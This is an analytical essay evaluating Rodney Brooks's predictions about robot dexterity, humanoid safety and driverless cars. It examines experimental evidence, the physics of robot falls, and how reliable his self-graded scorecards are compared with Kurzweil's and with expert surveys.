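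### What the robot should learn

Brooks objects to the goal of training, separately from his complaint about data. In reinforcement learning, a robot learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing its current action from its current sensor readings. Brooks thinks people often work differently. Someone lighting a match follows a plan with several stages, using touch to adjust each stage or to tell when to start the next. A robot would therefore have to learn how to plan in small subtasks and how to modify the plan in response to touch.

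Robot training was already moving that way when he wrote this. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 first chooses the next subtask, such as picking up a plate, and then produces about a second of movement at a time. It therefore has something like a plan, but not the quick corrections. When an object slips, a person's grip tightens within about a tenth of a second, and a robot that works in one-second stretches would not normally adjust that soon. Brooks was right about what touch should do, but he overgeneralized about what researchers were trying to teach robots.

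In January 2026 Brooks said he was confident, "at least for the next ten years", that the companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. He was less sure of his argument that learning may not be the right approach to dexterity at all, which he admitted "may not hold up". He had hinted at this argument when a researcher asked him how many reinforcement learning students to recruit. Brooks wrote back that steam engines didn't need to learn how to move because people designed and built them.

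### Experiments on robot hands

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested the argument about data by measuring how well robots do with vision alone and how much they gain from touch or force.

The most direct challenge to Brooks is *EgoScale* (2026), by researchers at Nvidia and several universities. They trained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video of people using their hands, with the hand movements labelled. They then gave it a small amount of matching data from people and robots, and tested it on a robot hand with 22 independent movements. The average success rate was 54% higher than without the video. The model also got better at predicting hand movements by a similar amount each time the researchers doubled the video, so if that trend continues, companies that collect a lot of it are not wasting their money.

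Physical Intelligence tried tasks that Brooks had held up as a challenge. His essay praises Holson's "humanoid robot Olympics", fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do, in five events with three medal levels each. Three months later the company reported that its robots, which had two-fingered grippers, cameras and no sense of touch, had done the gold-medal task in three of the events, including opening a lock with a key and washing a greasy frying pan. They succeeded in about half of their attempts. They couldn't try the laundry task Brooks had singled out, hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out, because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

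Brooks would rightly say that a robot that succeeds half the time is useless in a factory, and that the company trained it separately for each task. But he had expected such tasks to need touch, and the robot got surprisingly far using vision. The obstacle with the shirt was the gripper's shape, which more data of any kind would not have changed.

*ForceVLA* (2025), by Jiawen Yu and colleagues, gives Brooks's view more support. They added a force sensor to the wrist of a robot arm and compared the result with a similar vision-only model on five tasks that involve pressing against something, such as inserting a plug, wiping a board and peeling a cucumber. Force sensing raised the average success rate by about 23 percentage points, and the robot inserted the plug in up to 80% of trials. A single wrist sensor is very crude compared with the 17,000 receptors in a human hand, so better sensing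 might help a good deal more.

Simulators can help make up for the shortage of data, because they can calculate the force at every contact. In 2019 OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. The real hand used no touch sensors. Cameras tracked the cube's position, and sensors inside the cube measured how its faces were turned. The hand completed 60% of trials that needed 15 turns, but only 20% of the hardest ones, which needed 26. A hard plastic cube is fairly easy to simulate, but skin, cloth and food are much harder, and they make up a large part of what people handle at home or in a hospital.

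These results fit a weaker version of Brooks's claim. Video can teach a robot what to do and roughly where to put its fingers, and force or touch data helps it do this reliably when contact matters. He is right that the missing data is important, but wrong if he thinks the data that companies do collect is of little use. The faster progress that Playground measured in late 2026, led by general-purpose language models, also makes a confident ten-year prediction risky.

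Pras Velagapudi of Agility Robotics told Fernholz that general-purpose robots can be valuable without human-level hands. Brooks's standard is fair for the companies he was answering, which promise to replace human workers in their existing jobs, but a company that only wants its robots to move boxes doesn't need to meet it.

### Why a falling robot is dangerous

The other half of the essay is about legs. The human body is springy, and the Achilles tendon stores energy on one step and returns it on the next. A simple two-legged mechanical model can walk down a gentle slope without a motor. Today's humanoids are stiff, and most balance with a method about 56 years old, which uses force sensors in the soles to keep the robot's weight over its feet. Companies now seem to add reinforcement learning to it. When the robot starts to tip, strong motors pump in energy to correct it, and if this works,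 the legs push the extra energy into the ground within a few hundred milliseconds. Otherwise, the robot falls with its heavy metal legs moving fast.

Brooks argues that a full-sized humanoid is much more dangerous to stand next to than people who have stood near a half-sized one may expect. If a robot is *s* times as large in every direction, its mass is *s*³ times as large, so a robot 1.5 times as tall has 3.375 times the mass, and one twice as tall has 8 times the mass. He concludes that the energy grows by the same factors.

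This underestimates the energy released in a fall, which is the robot's mass times gravity times the height its centre of mass drops. That height also grows with *s*, so the total grows with *s*⁴. The table starts from an imaginary robot that is 0.9 metres tall and weighs 10 kilograms, with its centre of mass halfway up.

| Height | Mass | Brooks's factor (*s*³) | Energy of a fall | Factor for a fall (*s*⁴) |
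|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 m | 10 kg | 1 | 44 joules | 1 |
| 1.35 m | 34 kg | 3.4 | 223 joules | 5.1 |
| 1.80 m | 80 kg | 8 | 706 joules | 16 |

Brooks's factor of 8 is correct if the leg swings at the same speed in both robots. In his January scorecard he misremembered it and wrote that the danger grows roughly with the cube of the *weight*. By that rule, the tallest robot in the table would be 512 times as dangerous as the smallest.

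The calculation assumes that a bigger robot is a scaled-up copy of a small one, but companies can make tall robots lighter than that. The home robot NEO is about 1.68 metres tall but weighs only 30 kilograms, so a fall releases roughly 250 joules. An 80-kilogram person who topples over also releases about 700 joules, so energy alone doesn't explain why a falling robot is more dangerous. People are also softer, fall less often, and usually try not to land on anyone.

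Brooks advises everyone to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-sized robot that is walking. He once stood much too close to Digit, Agility's two-legged robot, when it fell, and has not gone near a walking one since. A reader asked why a robot couldn't cut the power to its motors as soon as it detected a fall. Brooks replied that the limbs would still hit a person "like an axe falling on you" because they would already be moving.

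A commenter who seems to work at Agility replied that factories can keep humanoids in a separate area, as they do with other industrial robots. The commenter also said that a 24-month plan for a humanoid that can safely leave that area was conservative. Brooks told the commenter not to expect one that soon. Aaron Prather of ASTM International, which sets technical standards, told Fernholz that humanoids aren't inherently unsafe but need clear rules, especially in homes. A humanoid in a separate area can work without meeting Brooks's standard, but it loses much of its advantage over a machine designed for the job.

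### What would refute the 2025 prediction

In March 2025, six months before the essay, Brooks put both conclusions into one of his five predictions for the decade up to 2036. He wrote that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036" and that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to be near people unless someone invents new kinds of mechanism. "Beyond" is odd, because he introduced the five predictions by noting that none of them covers what happens after the ten years.

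The word "pathetic" is a bigger problem. In his first review, Brooks wrote that dexterity in actual use "may improve markedly" and still be pathetic. A robot that could sort screws, pack lunches and fold any garment might count as pathetic compared with a surgeon or a pianist. If he uses the word that loosely, hardly anything could prove him wrong.

His own examples would make a better test. A robot would have to light a match in about seven seconds, find the right object in a bag without seeing it, and hang up a shirt with an inside-out sleeve. To count as "deployable", it would have to do these things reliably in ordinary use at a customer's workplace or home, with nobody controlling it. Brooks is wrong if robots on sale before 2036 can do all of this, and right if they can do it only in laboratories or only with a separate machine for each task. On the evidence of 2026, he is more likely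 to be right than wrong, mainly because reliable hardware takes years to develop and sell, but the outcome is much less certain than his tone suggests.

The part about safety is harder to refute because of the exception for new mechanisms. 1X told Fernholz that NEO has new mechanisms that make it "uniquely safe and compliant around people". If NEO turns out to be safe, Brooks can say that its mechanisms fall under this exception. He would be clearly wrong only if regulators allowed a robot of the present stiff design to walk among people.

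Brooks also expects the word "humanoid" to change its meaning. He predicts that within fifteen years, robots with wheels for feet, one to three arms, simple grippers or suction cups, and eyes in their hands will do many specialised jobs, and everyone will still call them humanoids. Such a robot could be a great commercial success without affecting his prediction about walking, but it would still count in the test of dexterity, which covers hands in use on any kind of robot.

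## What the scores add up to, and how far self-grading can be trusted

By July 2026 Brooks had ruled on 23 of the 39 dates in his two tables, one on cars and one on robotics and AI. He counts 19 of them as right. A twentieth, for the first driverless freeway lane, was also literally right, but he later changed its colour to the one for "too optimistic".

| Dates | Right | Right, later called too optimistic | Too pessimistic | Too optimistic | Hemming and hawing | Total |
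|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, NET | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Robotics and AI, NET | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Robotics and AI, BY | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Robotics and AI, bare year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both tables | 19 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 23 |

Twenty out of 23 is a high score (87%), but 18 of the 23 are "no earlier than" (NET) dates, which hold as long as the event doesn't happen before the date given. The four BY dates are all about opinion. Three concern what academics or journalists would say about deep learning, and the fourth concerns general agreement on a "next big thing". Only one scored date in these tables is a prediction of when a machine would be in use, the bare "2025" for the conversational agent, and Brooks marks it as a miss.

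His spaceflight table has four BY dates about real events, and he got two right. A private company took people on a suborbital flight in 2018, and SpaceX took astronauts into orbit in 2020. He expected a second American company to reach orbit with a crew by 2022, but Boeing didn't do so until June 2024. The fourth prediction was regular suborbital tourist flights by 2026, and in July Brooks reported that both companies in that business had paused flights with people aboard.

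Across all three tables, Brooks has scored five predictions that something would exist or fly by a given year. By his own marks, two were right and three were too optimistic. Five is a small sample, but these predictions support his view that he has been "a little too optimistic" better than the NET dates can, because a NET date can't be wrong by being too optimistic.

### Why a NET date is a weak test

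Any delay makes a NET prediction more likely to be right, whether the cause is a technical problem or a lack of money or interest. In January 2021 Brooks refused to let companies blame Covid for missing their targets, because his predictions were "precisely about the unexpected having bigger impact" than others allowed for. This is a fair rule for companies, but the unexpected events that delayed them also made his own predictions safer.

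The colour also doesn't show how risky a prediction was. A NET prediction is riskier the later its year, since the event has more time to happen first. "No colony on Mars before 2019" was safe and "no taxi service with free choice of destination before 2032" is very risky, but both would get the same green if they held. Green also doesn't distinguish an event that came a month after the date from one that is still fifty years away. Brooks uses light blue for that distinction, but he has applied it only to the freeway lane.

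The dates also depend on one another. Nine of the ten scored car dates are about driverless vehicles, and slow progress in that technology would make nearly all of them correct, so they are closer to one or two independent tests than to nine.

Finally, a NET date gives no probability. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose three people in 2018 forecast whether driverless taxis would reach 50 big American cities before 2028. The first says "not before 2028", which is 0% if taken literally. The second says 10% and the third 40%. The last two columns of the table show their average scores if each made the same forecast about ten similar events.

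| Forecast | Score if it doesn't happen | Score if it happens | Average if 1 of 10 happens | Average if 4 of 10 happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not before 2028" (0%) | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

If the taxis don't arrive in time, the flat "not before" gets a perfect score for that event. Over many events, though, flat predictions score worse than the right probabilities. Brooks's colours can't show this, because a near certainty and a slight preference get the same colour. He hasn't said so, but he may well have meant "probably not before 2028", in which case he would resemble the second forecaster.

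By Brooks's own grading, one of the 18 events with NET dates happened early, the one about venture capitalists. If each date is read as a forecast of a 0% chance that the event would happen earlier, his average Brier score is 0.056. Giving every event a 10% chance would have scored 0.054. If the 2032 taxi date also counts as wrong, the averages are 0.11 for Brooks and 0.10 for the 10% forecasts.

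### What the dates were worth in 2018

That comparison is a little unfair to Brooks, because in 2018 many people would not have said 10%. The carmakers' 2017 forecasts were confident and wrong, and someone who believed such forecasts might have given each of the 18 events 90%. That person's average score would be between 0.72 and 0.77, many times worse than Brooks's. Brooks noticed how quickly people forgot this earlier optimism. Three years after the original post, he wrote that reactions to some of his predictions had gone from "really, that long in the future?" to "of course".

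This is a good defence of the dates that contradicted what other people expected, namely the four on taxi services and the one on electric cars, which readers attacked as too pessimistic. It is a much weaker defence of the others, since hardly anyone was promising that cities would close districts to human drivers by 2027, or that one robot would soon wash elderly people and help them out of bed.

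It also draws attention to his weakest result, the 2032 date for taxis that let riders choose their destination. He disagreed with the industry most sharply on this prediction, and a forecast halfway between his and the companies' would have been closer than either.

### One person defines the words and looks for the evidence

Brooks wrote the predictions, and he also decides what their words mean, searches for evidence and awards the marks. Newspapers have still treated his scorecards as a corrective to other people's hype. The Los Angeles Times, for example, said Brooks was "here to put it all in perspective" when it introduced the sixth scorecard.

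Readers have complained most about the definitions. In a Hacker News thread on *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, the commenter bhelkey accused Brooks of "heavy handed rules lawyering" over driverless cars. As evidence, bhelkey cited California figures for 2024, in which Waymo's cars drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement and Zoox's about 28,000. These figures don't settle the matter because they don't count remote advice. A disengagement means that the automated system stops driving, usually because a test driver takes over.

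Brooks's defenders can also accuse the other side of moving the goalposts. In the discussion of the previous scorecard that included sashank_1509 and benreesman, a commenter called Denzel said Waymo's supporters did this by looking only at taxi rides in big cities. Denzel argued that the original promise was that people could send their own cars anywhere without a driver. Both complaints are reasonable, so it would help to have a judge who did not write the prediction.

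An outside judge might also have found evidence that Brooks missed. He predicted that driverless vehicles built for delivering packages would not operate in a major American city before 2023, even in a very restricted area. In January 2022 he wrote that no such vehicles were delivering packages anywhere, and that apart from food robots on campuses there was "nothing close" on city streets. But in April 2021 Nuro had started delivering pizzas for Domino's in part of Houston, in a small road vehicle with no room for a driver. That was much closer than Brooks acknowledged, though his date can stand, because a pizza is arguably not a package and a trial with one restaurant is not the sustainable business he had asked for.

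In the same post he wrote that nobody was working on garages where cars park themselves. Bosch and Mercedes-Benz had been developing such a system in Stuttgart since before his original predictions. German regulators approved it for commercial use in a garage at the city's airport on 30 November 2022, a month before his date. His prediction requires the garage to make a profit from the system, and the companies did not show that it did, so he was probably right again. But he was right by a much smaller margin than he realised, and not for the reason he gave.

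### Dates he called early

Brooks awarded five of the 23 marks in July 2026, before their dates had arrived. He labelled them clearly, with one asterisk for a 2027 date and two for a 2028 date, and explained each decision. The two 2027 dates, on electric cars and on districts without human drivers, are now less than a month away, and the marks for them are safe.

Brooks will probably be right about all three predictions dated 2028, but he marked them too early. They have another year to run, so he was using one forecast to score another. Even if each has only a 5% chance of failing, there is a 14% chance that at least one will. Within four months of his marking them, Waymo had passed the ten cities he assumed it would reach in 2026, and robot software had begun to improve much faster.

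In these two tables, he scored predictions before their dates arrived only when that helped him. The same post says that his other date for districts without human drivers, BY 2031, is "in grave danger", but he left that prediction open. He was right to wait on a date more than four years away, and he should have waited on the 2028 dates too.

In the spaceflight table he did rule against himself on one prediction before its deadline, regular tourist flights by 2026, but his account of it is confused in a way that anyone checking the draft could have caught. He introduces the section by saying that unexpected events guarantee that both of his early calls there were correct. Several paragraphs later he says that the flights will not happen in time and that he was too optimistic.

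Brooks plans to mention each prediction again when its year comes, so he can then correct any early mark that turns out to be wrong.

### The altered year

Brooks openly corrected a typo in one row in January 2019. The restricted taxi date changed from NET 2022 to NET 2021 in January 2022, but he did not announce that change, and he has twice said that he had not changed the text.

The change from 2022 to 2021 was almost certainly a copying mistake. Brooks marked the date as right in January 2022, when a NET 2022 prediction can first be scored, though he could have marked a NET 2021 prediction a year earlier. The change made the prediction slightly safer, because he no longer had to be right about 2021, but it would affect the mark only if a qualifying service had started that year. The nearest candidate is Cruise's first ride in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel, late in 2021. That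 ride was not a taxi service, since the passenger worked for Cruise, the company did not let him bring his three-year-old, and two colleagues talked to him through the car.

The mistake matters mainly as a sign of how carefully anyone checks the tables. It went uncorrected in every scorecard from 2022 on, as well as in the final version in July 2026. Readers can find it only because Brooks left the original post online, as he had promised. He made other comparisons harder in January 2024, when he removed the comments from earlier years because the column had become long and thin, and referred readers to the 2023 scorecard. The latest tables alone therefore don't show how his rulings on taxis developed.

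### Predictions that never get a mark

Brooks wrote in 2022, "Sometimes I throw in a new side prediction in these review notes." He doesn't give these side predictions a colour grade, nor the ones in his essays and interviews. If he did, his record on language models would look much worse, because he repeatedly underestimated what they would do.

The forecasts he got wrong are among his most striking remarks, so they are not a fair sample of everything he has said. But they show a kind of pessimism that could hardly appear in the tables, because only one row describes what a language system would be able to do, and he thinks he was too optimistic there.

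Some of Brooks's unscored statements are more precise than his scored ones. In January 2025 he gave what he calls his third law of robotics, that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time, and another ten years for each further nine. A robot that could do a job in a laboratory in 2025 would reach 99.9% in 2035 at the earliest, and 99.99% in 2045 at the earliest. That prediction is bolder and clearer than "dexterous robot hands generally available", and he could easily add it to his list.

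The same scorecard includes a forecast due in January 2027. Brooks wrote that Waymo had two years to expand fast enough, with profitability in sight, to raise the money to expand to all large American cities. If it failed, he thought remotely assisted cars would not be used on a large scale for another decade or two. Waymo has since expanded quickly and borrowed billions of dollars. It is less clear whether profits are in sight, and Brooks has not said how he would decide.

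He also promised in that post to publish a new set of predictions a year later, which would provide "real meat" for checking his accuracy. In January 2026 he instead added his five undated predictions from March 2025. He can comment on these every January until 2036 without having to mark any of them wrong. The 2018 list was better designed because he had to judge at least one of its predictions in most years.

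### A robot maker as a judge of robots

Brooks's company Robust.AI sells its carts to warehouses and factories, where many humanoid companies also hope to find their first customers. A warehouse owner who expects a capable humanoid within two years has a reason not to buy a cart now. Brooks may be right that humanoids are further away than their makers say, but telling readers so also helps his own business.

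Brooks advertises Robust.AI more directly in the scorecards, where he presents its cart as a model for other robots. The company has also reprinted his new predictions on its website, in Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (2026).

This interest could have influenced four of the 23 marks, those on robots that move around homes, deliver parcels or care for the elderly. In each case he decided that what other companies and laboratories had shown did not count. The interest can't explain his treatment of taxis, which Robust.AI does not make. It also isn't the source of his views on robot bodies, which he published decades before founding the company. He has also made money from humanoids, at Rethink Robotics.

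Brooks's reputation may influence his grading more than his business does. He is now well known for having been right when others were carried away, and a red date on any prediction would weaken that reputation a little.

Brooks admitted in 2022 that he was probably not unbiased. He noted that he had founded six AI and robotics companies, and that people who disagreed with him would dismiss him because of his experience. "Perhaps those who agree with me should also dismiss me for the same reason!!" he added. In 2025 he advised readers to be cautious about his opinion of humanoids because he had built more of them than anyone else. These warnings help readers decide how much to trust him, but they don't replace grading by a neutral judge.

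### Errors he volunteered

Self-grading works badly if the grader hides his mistakes, and Brooks mostly doesn't. All 43 rows from 2018 are still in the final tables, including the embarrassing ones. He called his cynicism about venture capitalists "stupid of me", although nobody could have proved that prediction wrong. He admitted that Cruise had fooled him and that he had overlooked the parcel delivery date for a year. He also marked his conversational agent prediction as a miss when he could have claimed success by citing the memory functions of current chatbots.

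In January 2026 Brooks revealed that he had almost predicted when Bitcoin would fall to $200. It cost about $13,000 at the end of 2017, which he thought was absurd, but he left the prediction out because he knew nothing about the subject. Bitcoin instead rose above $100,000. In 2019 he also declined a reader's invitation to make predictions about energy, since he wrote only about fields where he felt he had some expertise. This restraint was sensible and probably improved his score, but it means the score measures how well he forecasts robots and cars, not his forecasting in general.

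Brooks did not take his early success too seriously. After the first year, he wrote that none of his predictions had been wrong so far and that "there is only one direction to go from here!"

### Marking the dates again

One way to find out how much his grading matters is to mark the 23 dates again, using the evidence available in December 2026 and the same meaning of "driverless" in every row. These marks change:

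- The 2032 date for taxis with free choice of destination becomes too pessimistic.
- The prediction that the popular press would declare the era of deep learning over by 2020 becomes wrong, because the article he cited did not say that.
- The 2025 date for the conversational agent becomes right.
- Four dates go back to being open. Three are the 2028 dates he called early, and the other is the BY 2027 date for a "next big thing" beyond deep learning, since language models are deep learning.
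- Two dates drop out. One had already passed when he published it, and he gave no evidence for the other, about venture capitalists.

That leaves 17 dates, of which 15 (88%) are right, compared with 87% by his own count. If a judge counted Nuro's pizzas as packages, the 88% would fall to 82%.

Brooks's generous marks and his harsh ones nearly cancel out. His choice of questions matters far more than any bias in his own favour, since 13 of the 15 correct dates are still NET ("no earlier than") dates.

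### Ray Kurzweil's score

Self-grading can be much less accurate than Brooks's. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who is famous for his optimism about technology, published a book describing the world of 2009 in detail. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of its predictions and judged 127 of them, or 86%, entirely or essentially correct, which is almost the same as Brooks's figure.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, then recruited volunteers to judge 172 predictions from the same book. Of their 531 verdicts, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 43% were "false" or "weakly false". The rest were undecided. The volunteers gave Kurzweil about half the success rate he had given himself. A similar panel might be harsher on Brooks than the second marking above, but it could not easily halve his score, because most of his NET dates are safe under any reasonable definition.

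The two men also made different kinds of prediction. Kurzweil described what people would be using in 2009, so he was wrong whenever something arrived late. For example, he expected long-distance roads that guided cars while the driver relaxed. Brooks predicted that the first freeway lane for driverless cars would not open before 2021. No such lane existed in 2009 or in 2021, so the same delay made Kurzweil wrong and Brooks right. New technology is usually late, which gives Brooks an advantage unrelated to how honestly either man grades himself.

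### Expert surveys and forecasting platforms

It is fairer to compare Brooks with other specialists who made forecasts at about the same time. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks, and recorded the year by which the typical respondent gave AI a 50% chance of success. Unlike a NET date, such a forecast can be too early or too late.

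The researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, but Figure's robot was still far slower than an employee in late 2026. They expected AI to write good high school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT could do so about three years earlier. They thought AI would take until about 2050 to match the best students in the Putnam competition, a famously hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, but by 2026 AI was already proving new theorems.

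The experts were too optimistic about robot hands and much too pessimistic about reasoning. Brooks also underestimated reasoning in his remarks on language models, but he didn't share the experts' optimism about hands. His judgment about hands is better evidence of his skill than the number of dates he marked green, because he did better than other well-informed people on the subject he knows best.

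The survey answers also depended heavily on wording. Grace's team asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave even odds by 2061. The team asked others the same question about every *occupation*, and they gave a date of 2138. Using outside experts and careful statistics does not remove the problem of definitions that affects Brooks's scorecards.

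Industry opinion on robotaxis has moved towards Brooks's view. In a 2023 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, executives and other specialists expected robotaxis to be available on a large scale by 2030, and their expected dates for automated driving were two or three years later than in 2021. Brooks had predicted in 2018 that robotaxis would not reach 50 cities before 2028.

In the discussion of *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01*, the commenter qznc suggested that anyone who wants a credible scorecard should put it on a third-party platform such as Metaculus or Manifold, where many people give probabilities for the same question and somebody else normally decides the result. The staff of a good platform also ask for exact conditions in advance. When a reader asked Brooks in 2018 to explain what "dexterous" means, he replied with a joke, but platform staff would have made him explain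 it before accepting the question.

Forecasting platforms make predictions easier to check, but not necessarily more accurate. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. For one question, the forecasters predicted that by June 2022 the best AI system would solve about 13% of a set of difficult school mathematics problems. It solved about 50%. The forecasters were as surprised by language models as Brooks was, but they had written down a number and agreed on the test beforehand, so nobody could dispute whether they had been wrong.
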